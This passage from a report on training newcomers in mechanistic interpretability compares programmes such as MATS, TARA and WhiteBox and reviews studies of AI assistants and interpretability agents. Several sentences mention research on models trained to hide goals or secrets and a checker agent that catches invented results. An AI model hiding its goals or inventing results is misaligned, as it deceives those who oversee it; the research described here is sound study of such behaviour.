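The same budget buys about 93 hours a month, or roughly three hours a day, on the sixteen H200s that a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. That is enough for planned experiments, but not for the slow trial and error beginners learn by. MATS allots each fellow 60 percent more for computing than for living expenses. Offering the same computing budget to the 480 or so people who reached the final stage in summer 2026 without an offer would have cost about $9 million for ten weeks, as much as the whole NDIF grant. Programmes have plenty of computing power because someone pays for it, so we can't use their figures to judge whether a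 self-taught student without such a budget has enough.

The number of mentors also complicates the claim. The unsigned analysis gives about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in a round, which would hardly be a shortage at a university. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in the summer of 2022, but only 27 percent for the winter of 2026. Plenty of researchers are willing to mentor, but MATS is short of those it considers good enough, or of funding and desks for the rest. It would need about 500 mentors to give places to all 600 finalists at the present ratio, more than it could get without lowering its standards.

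Programme staff can take on some of the mentors' work. Since the winter of 2022–23, MATS has employed staff who meet fellows individually to help them plan and overcome obstacles. In the retrospective on 2023–24, the median fellow estimated that this support had saved them 10 hours, increased what they achieved by 10 percent, and was worth $1,000. This is useful but modest compared with mentoring, which 38 percent named as the most valuable part of the programme.

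Fellows can also help one another. In the 2024 survey, 82 percent called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of it, more than said the same of mentors. ARENA also relies on peer help by having people program in pairs. Unlike mentors, peers increase in number as a programme grows.

EleutherAI, the non-profit group that trained the Pythia models, ran a summer of open research projects, a cheaper format than a bootcamp that pays for housing. It expected about 100 applications. According to *A short retrospective on the EleutherAI Summer of Open AI Research*, more than 500 people applied and 142 were accepted across 12 projects. That is about a dozen people per project, ten times the number of fellows per MATS mentor. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 people were still active at the end. EleutherAI considered this a surprisingly good result, though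 losing 43 people would be alarming in the more expensive kind of bootcamp.

The admissions figures suggest that experienced supervision is scarcer than computing power for people who already have a funded place and want to study models of up to about 70 billion weights. Both are scarce for everyone else, including anyone who wants to work on the largest open models.

### Too many beginners

The same numbers could also mean that interpretability already has too many newcomers. By 2023, critics of programmes like MATS were making a more general version of this argument, that such programmes were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or further training for. MATS replied that year by pointing to its selection of applicants, its advertising to AI safety student groups, and the support it gives fellows.

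The argument applies especially to interpretability. Its exercises are free, well made and easy to run on an ordinary computer, and they produce striking pictures within hours. Its popularity may therefore reflect how pleasant it is to start more than how many researchers the field needs. Half of the presentations at MATS in early 2024 featured interpretability. The next year, Google DeepMind's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks, the goal that had drawn in many of those people. Interpretability was the favourite week in ARENA 8.0, but one participant asked whether the course should teach less of it now that the industry's priorities had shifted.

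There is some evidence that a shortage of jobs limits how much research trained people can do. In the 2024 survey, 39 percent of MATS alumni still wanted job recommendations. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that hiring had become "hyper-selective", that promising candidates could not get in, and that AI tools were raising the standard for applicants. If employers fill a fixed number of posts, training one more applicant changes who gets hired but not how much research gets done.

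The unsigned analysis also reports that mentors' average rating of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the summer of 2024 to the winter of 2026, although MATS had become far more selective. This could be because most of the extra applicants were weaker than those already applying. But mentors may grade fellows relative to their own cohort, which would keep the average flat even if later cohorts were stronger.

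One argument against turning beginners away is that the applicant numbers don't measure interest in interpretability alone. The 2,200 people who applied to MATS wanted to work in any part of AI safety, and many probably wanted a paid summer. Interpretability could also have many people with beginner skills and few who can study frontier-scale models. Many people can now trace a circuit in GPT-2 small, because bootcamps teach that, but far fewer can load a model with a trillion weights across several servers, design an experiment on its reasoning and tell a real result from a bug. The recommendations from MATS's interviews are consistent with this gap, since they include giving trainees access to production codebases. Such training would require more mentor time and computing than the present exercises do.

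The dispute depends largely on what happens to qualified applicants who do not get a place. If the finalists whom MATS rejects mostly go on to do useful research elsewhere, a shortage of mentors slows the field less than the programmes fear, but if most of them move into other work, each additional good mentor could help the field a great deal. MATS has the rejected finalists' names and scores, but nobody seems to have published what they did next.

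## Reports from local programmes and self-study, and experiments on learning with AI

Some people can't attend ARENA or MATS because they can't leave a job, a family or a country for weeks at a time. Some of them take part-time courses that a few organisers run in their cities, and others learn alone from free materials. Both groups can now use AI assistants to write the code that used to hold beginners up. Most of the evidence on the local programmes comes from organisers' reports to their funders, so the accounts of what went wrong are often more informative than the success rates.

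### WhiteBox Research in Manila

Clark Urzo, Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic founded WhiteBox Research in August 2023 to train people in Manila solely in mechanistic interpretability. They pointed out that Southeast Asia has about 700 million people and had almost no other AI safety training. A furnished one-bedroom flat in Manila cost $250 to $400 a month, so a researcher's grant would last far longer there than in London or Berkeley. WhiteBox Research raised about $74,000, with $12,420 from the crowdfunding site Manifund and $61,460 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety.

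WhiteBox's first fellowship ran for five months in 2024 and took 10 to 15 hours a week, mostly in eight-hour Saturday sessions. WhiteBox accepted 13 of the 53 people who applied, and the average age of those accepted was 21. Applicants solved visual puzzles, wrote essays about alignment, worked on coding problems that were hard for GPT-4, and had an interview. Because WhiteBox chose promising beginners over experienced programmers, it had to teach much of what ARENA expects participants to know already. It expected to leave most of the interpretability material for the second phase.

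Ten of the 13 got that far. According to a mid-2024 report by WhiteBox Research, six were working alone on problems from a list of 200 that Nanda had published for newcomers. Two were using sparse autoencoders to study models with hidden behaviours, and the other two were interns working on cybersecurity tests. In a hackathon during the training phase, the winning team repeated a published study of a GPT-2 neuron that predicts the word "an", then used the same methods to find what makes the model choose between "has" and "have".

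Fellows also came third in one outside hackathon and shared first place in another. But Kyle Reynoso, a WhiteBox staff member and machine learning engineer, advised the third-place team and was a member of the first-place team, so these results don't show what the fellows could do alone.

The founders published forecasts as well as results. They gave a 54 percent chance that fellows would solve or make substantial progress on at least four of Nanda's problems by the end of September 2024, with write-ups at least as rigorous as the original "an" study. They gave a 75 percent chance that the programme would lead at least one fellow to win a substantial research post, fellowship or grant by the end of that year. Both targets are much harder to meet than a rise in self-rated skill. The forecasts also show that the founders had modest expectations for people with a few months of part-time training.

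Mentors were also scarce in Manila. Renan Araujo, who directed $12,000 to the project through Manifund, had predicted that finding experienced mentors would be its main challenge. WhiteBox found three mentors, although it asked outside researchers for only about 45 minutes a week online to guide one or two fellows.

The Long-Term Future Fund granted another $93,200 in September 2024. Brian Tan described this as enough for the smaller of two budgets for a second cohort. The founders had hoped to open a third round to the whole region in mid-2025, but there seems to be no record of one, and WhiteBox has probably closed. Tan has moved to another organisation, and the Luma listing for *Intro to AI Safety Talk* describes Reynoso as WhiteBox's former learning director.

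The talk was for AI Safety Diliman, a new group at the University of the Philippines that trains people for alignment research or governance. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) reports that the group's first accelerator was on governance. The city still has an AI safety community, but people there who want to learn interpretability now have to turn to a programme that started in Australia.

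### TARA's Saturday courses

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) began in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025. For 14 weeks, participants met every Saturday and studied for about three and a half more hours during the week, roughly 11 hours a week in total. They worked through ARENA's materials in pairs, at about one ARENA day per week. At that pace the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so TARA dropped reinforcement learning. It kept five weeks on transformers and interpretability, and ended with three weeks of projects. One teaching assistant supported both cities online.

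*Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) reports that 46 people applied to TARA, which accepted 21 without interviewing them. Nineteen finished, which required attending at least 10 of the 14 sessions and completing a project. Participants also paid a deposit of A$150 at the start and got A$165 back at the end. A completion rate of 90 percent is very good for a part-time course. The deposit and the fixed Saturdays may both have helped, but their effects can't be separated with only one cohort.

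The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant (very roughly US$600). The organisers later noted that the figure would have been much higher if they had not volunteered or been paid from other grants. This largely explains why TARA cost less per person than WhiteBox, which spent about US$5,700 per accepted fellow on a longer programme that paid its staff.

| | WhiteBox, first cohort | TARA, first cohort |
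|---|---|---|
| Dates | Feb–Aug 2024 | Mar–May 2025 |
| Applied | 53 | 46 |
| Accepted | 13 | 21 |
| Outcome | 10 reached the research phase | 19 finished |
| Hours a week | 10–15 | about 11 |
| Cost per person accepted | about US$5,700 | about US$600 |
| Includes organisers' pay | yes | no |

Hardware was a small part of the original budget in Manifund's *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*. The organisers set aside about $2,440 to rent GPUs from Google for the whole cohort, and about $3,170 for food. GPU costs can be this low when everyone works on small models. The organisers estimated that flying people in and housing them, as ARENA does, would have multiplied the budget by five to ten.

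According to *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*, nine of the 15 graduates whom TARA tracked had a fellowship or an AI safety job within a year. Four other graduates were not tracked, so the share among all 19 is between 47 and 68 percent. Some would probably have found a position without TARA, since 45 percent of participants were already full-time professionals. The projects varied widely. One graduate was writing a paper based on a project that used probes to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons, and another participant had worked on improving Neuronpedia.

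TARA has since grown quickly. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports about 75 accepted participants for the first round of 2026, in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Tokyo, Singapore and Manila. According to *Announcing TARA*, each remote assistant was to guide about 26 people in two cities. TARA advertised the second round's teaching job at A$80 an hour for 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that comes to A$14,560, or about A$560 per participant if each assistant still guides 26 people, which is very cheap for supervision in this field.

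One teaching assistant can support 26 learners because the job is mostly helping with exercises that have known answers. Supervising 26 research projects at once would be much harder. Even in the exercises, participants complained that partners were sometimes too far apart in skill, which slowed both of them down.

### SEACrowd and the trouble with remote research

SEACrowd, a volunteer community that builds AI models and datasets for Southeast Asian languages, ran an online-only apprenticeship in 2024–25 that started beginners from across the region directly on research with experienced mentors. Samuel Cahyawijaya, a lead mentor who works at the AI company Cohere, lists eleven apprentices on three projects. The projects produced two workshop papers and a dataset of dialogues.

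One of the papers is interpretability research on multilingual models, which may drift into English when prompted in a less common language. The team studied how these models arrange languages in their activations, then found a way to steer a model back to the right language without retraining it. An apprentice who speaks one of those languages notices this problem in ordinary use. The Northeastern course tries to create the same advantage by recruiting doctoral students from other fields.

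Cahyawijaya reports that many apprentices could not keep up a research project for months alongside their full-time jobs. Within a team, one or two people often did most of the technical work and burned out, while the others felt they were slowing everyone down and disengaged. Mentors were volunteers in different time zones, and teams with several mentors sometimes got inconsistent advice. The apprenticeship was supposed to end when the paper was ready, rather than on a set date, which hurt motivation in the long middle stretch when experiments were failing.

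For 2026, SEACrowd set fixed dates, from 1 February to 30 June, and planned stricter selection, a midterm presentation and enough mentors that a team could carry on if one mentor got too busy. EleutherAI's online summer projects lost 43 of 142 people, while TARA lost two of 21. The difference is probably due partly to TARA's regular in-person meetings and partly to its use of exercises that can be finished, rather than research that may not work.

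### Africa, South Asia and Latin America

Interpretability training is rarer in these regions than AI safety activity in general. Cape Town has the most established base. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that AI Safety South Africa ran a 2026 fellowship there on how AI systems cooperate, that the University of Cape Town was among its partners, and that the cloud company Lambda donated GPUs.

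A larger fellowship started in Cape Town in November. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* offers about 20 researchers $3,000 a month, housing and a return flight to work with AI safety mentors until February 2027. The fellowship recruits internationally, so it brings experienced people to the city but may not train many South Africans.

Local programmes can struggle to raise even small sums. AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* asked Manifund donors for $2,500 to run monthly training and mentoring sessions, and had raised nothing with 28 days left. The $2,500 is less than a third of what MATS allots each fellow for one month of computing.

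In Latin America, Condor Camp has run short AI safety camps for university students in Mexico City and São Paulo. Condor Global Southeast Asia offered a similar free camp in Singapore in December 2024, with travel paid. A three-day camp can introduce students to the field and some people in it, but it is too short to teach anyone to trace a circuit. In South Asia, TARA listed Bengaluru, Delhi and Hyderabad among the target cities for its second 2026 round, depending on the strength of applications. Venkatesh studied circuits alone in Bengaluru, which suggests that some people there would be ready for more than an introduction.

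### Open communities and hackathons

Online communities require less commitment but also offer less training. *AI Safety Cohere Labs* (Munim, 2024) describes a series of more than a dozen talks in an open-science community run by Cohere's research arm. The speakers included a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute, who gave a beginner's introduction to mechanistic interpretability, and another who used the logit lens and sparse autoencoders to recover secrets that a model had been trained to keep. Listeners can learn from the talks what counts as a good explanation, but they get no practice in producing one.

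Learners can get practice at Apart Research's weekend hackathons, which anyone can join. Apart invites promising participants to continue in its research programme, and it invited all five WhiteBox fellows who placed in its events. Tan calls the hackathons a great global way into AI safety research, though he wrote this in support of Apart's fundraising and his own fellows had benefited from them.

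A two-day event works well for a question that a team can answer with a small model and existing code, like the one about "has" and "have". It works much less well for learning to handle a large model, because loading and debugging one could take the whole weekend.

### Learning alone with Nanda's guide

Neel Nanda's guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, is meant to get someone with basic Python and some machine learning to the point of doing their own research. He divides the process into three stages:

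1. **Basics, for at most a month of full-time work (about 200 hours).** The learner builds a small transformer, then learns patching, probes and how to use a ready-made sparse autoencoder. In one exercise, an AI model writes 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. The learner subtracts the average activations for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones, adds the difference to the model's activations while it writes, and has another AI model rate how happy the results sound.
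2. **Throwaway projects of one to five days each, for two to four weeks.** Nanda recommends trying another approach after two hours without learning anything. After two or three dead ends, it is fine to drop the problem. He tells learners not to worry about whether a project is original.
3. **Longer projects, in sprints of one or two weeks.** After each sprint the learner drops the project unless it looks really promising. The successful ones end in a public write-up, which Nanda considers the best credential a newcomer can have.

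At TARA's 11 hours a week, the first stage would take about 18 weeks, and the first two stages together six to eight months.

Nanda says interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because there is plenty of teaching material, it doesn't need much computing power, and experiments give quick feedback, though he admits he is heavily biased. Kaieda's experience with ARENA's exercises suggests that this is true of the methods as long as the model is small.

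The same is true of many real questions about moderately sized open models. A learner can test whether Qwen3 has a direction for some concept, or whether a model trained to hide a goal reveals it in its activations. Some questions about reasoning models don't require access to activations. For example, researchers can delete a certain type of sentence from a model's written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

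The claim stops being true well before frontier scale. Nanda advises newcomers to avoid mixture-of-experts models, which he finds a pain to interpret, and notes that larger models need more GPUs. This is sensible advice for a beginner, but it rules out Kimi K3 and its successor. Reasoning models are also a problem, because most interpretability methods explain a single run of the model, while a reasoned answer takes thousands of runs, each depending on the token chosen in the previous one. Nanda thinks the field has neglected this. He also warns that his guide is often enough for academic research but that most companies expect much stronger engineering. Remote access to hosted models could help with the hardware, but not with interpreting reasoning models or learning engineering.

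Many people who study alone also don't finish. TARA's graduates put their chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone at 42 percent on average, and nine of the 19 put it at 30 percent or less. These are guesses by people who had just succeeded with a group, but they fit ARENA participants' remarks that the main benefit of the programme was structure and motivation.

People who study alone also have nobody to tell them that a topic is exhausted. Nanda describes research fads that last a year or so, and he thought small improvements to sparse autoencoders were at the tail end of one. Someone catching up from published papers can easily start on such a topic just as everyone else is leaving it. He also observes that new researchers often become confident in their ideas before they learn to recognise the bad ones. For these reasons he treats finding a mentor as a major priority, and he says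 he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting makes. He thinks the methods are easy to learn alone, but he doesn't make the same claim about research.

### What AI assistants do to learning

Nanda thinks it is a mistake not to use AI models for coding. He noticed a striking improvement in his MATS fellows over about six months and credits much of it to better models. He had no control group, and MATS was becoming more selective at the same time, but other programmers report something similar.

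*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, a company that sells AI coding tools. Of these, 45 percent described doing familiar work faster and 36.9 percent described doing work that had previously been beyond them. A linguist who can't write PyTorch hopes for the second benefit. The paper also concludes that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developer. Newcomers to interpretability lack the years of experience that professional developers can draw on for this, so it matters whether people who learn with AI acquire that judgement.

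Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the experiment closest to a newcomer's situation. They had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, much as a student has to learn NNsight, and randomly assigned some of them to use an AI assistant. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI group scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, and didn't finish the task significantly faster. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person in the AI group did worse than about 77 percent of the group without AI.

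*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other experiments with conflicting results. In a supervised study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. But in a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI improved performance at the time and then lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people had to work alone. Fan and colleagues (2025) had 117 people write essays, and those with ChatGPT wrote better ones but learned no more than the rest.

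How people use the assistant may explain much of this. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains went mainly to people who asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was mainly to those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin also found the lowest scores among people who handed the work over to the assistant.

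Telling students to ask an AI assistant for explanations and write the code themselves is probably good advice, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main results. Participants were randomly assigned to have an assistant or not, but they chose how to use it, and stronger or more curious participants may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help in the second. In the last phase, without help, those who had asked for it solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask. A more robust finding is that participants' performance with AI overestimated their performance without it. A working notebook handed in at the end of term is therefore no longer good evidence that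 the student could write or explain it without AI.

In *AI Cosmos* (2026), people who used a purpose-built learning system gained 0.56 standard deviations more than people who used an ordinary assistant (margin of error 0.10 to 1.05). They gained only 0.34 more than people who used an AI model acting as a teacher, and that difference could have been due to chance. A student may therefore get much of the benefit by asking an ordinary model to teach.

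None of these experiments involved interpretability, where mistakes in work delegated to an AI assistant can be harder to notice. If an assistant builds a bad web page, the user can usually see the problem, but a patching script that overwrites the wrong token still runs and draws a heatmap.

### Agents that run the experiments

An agent, meaning an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, can now choose an experiment, run it and report the results, as well as write the script. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten agents do this on a standard student exercise. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and access to a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. It wrote its own test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted the one it judged the best match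 for the concept. Each agent attempted all 20 concepts three times.

The researchers compared each choice with a feature that human experts had picked, and averaged three scores:

- **Rank** is 100 × 2e / (f + e), where f and e are the average positions of the agent's feature and the experts' feature when all features are ordered by how strongly they respond to texts about the concept. If the experts' feature comes first and the agent's comes third, the score is 50.
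- **Activation** measures whether the feature responds more to texts about the concept than to other texts, including deliberately confusing ones, such as an English passage about Portuguese. A score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.
- **Steering** measures whether strengthening the feature makes the model's answers show more of the concept. An AI judge rates the answers from 0 to 4, and the score is the improvement over the better of two controls (no steering, or steering in a random direction), as a percentage of the 4 points.

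| | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' choice | 85.6 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that responds to a concept, but only about half as good at finding one that controls it. The best agent's feature raised the judge's rating by 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the experts' feature. As with probes, a feature that responds to Portuguese doesn't necessarily make the model write Portuguese.

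The agents could design contrasting sentences that ruled out false candidates, but they often misread the resulting measurements. Lincroft and colleagues' philosophy students had trouble with both design and interpretation. Pairing a novice with an agent would therefore solve the novice's difficulty with design, but both would still have trouble interpreting the results.

The benchmark is limited because an AI model did the judging and the agents had no internet access. The task was also narrow, since someone had already chosen the concept, model and layer. The agents' overall scores closely followed their general ability, so newer systems such as Claude Fable 5.2 would probably come closer to the experts.

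*Mechanist* (2026) gives agents much more freedom. A person describes a topic, and agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 propose hypotheses, choose from a library of 32 interpretability methods, run experiments and revise their ideas. Another agent checks that every reported number comes from an experiment that ran. This would catch invented results that a beginner might miss. But all the agents use the same model, so if one is wrong about what patching can establish, the checker probably will be too.

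Researchers also have trouble checking such work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent studied a model's components one at a time and reached explanations that seemed to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement hid deeper problems with the evaluation. Agents' answers are open-ended and can vary a lot between runs, and often nobody knows the true explanation. An agent that correctly explains a famous circuit, such as the John and Mary heads, may also have read about it during training.

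More access to a model's internals may not help an agent either. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for examining internals, including activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), gave interpretability agents no clear gain. Some agents work entirely from a model's behaviour, and outsiders who can only prompt a closed model may lose less than they think by using one. The lack of a clear gain could equally mean that nobody has yet built tools that agents can use well.

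Learners without a mentor can use an agent most safely on problems with known answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents on InterpBench, a set of small networks whose circuits researchers already know. A student could use the same networks to check an agent's explanations and then their own, and would soon see how convincing a wrong explanation can look. This kind of check is not available for a model with a trillion weights, because researchers do not already know its circuits.
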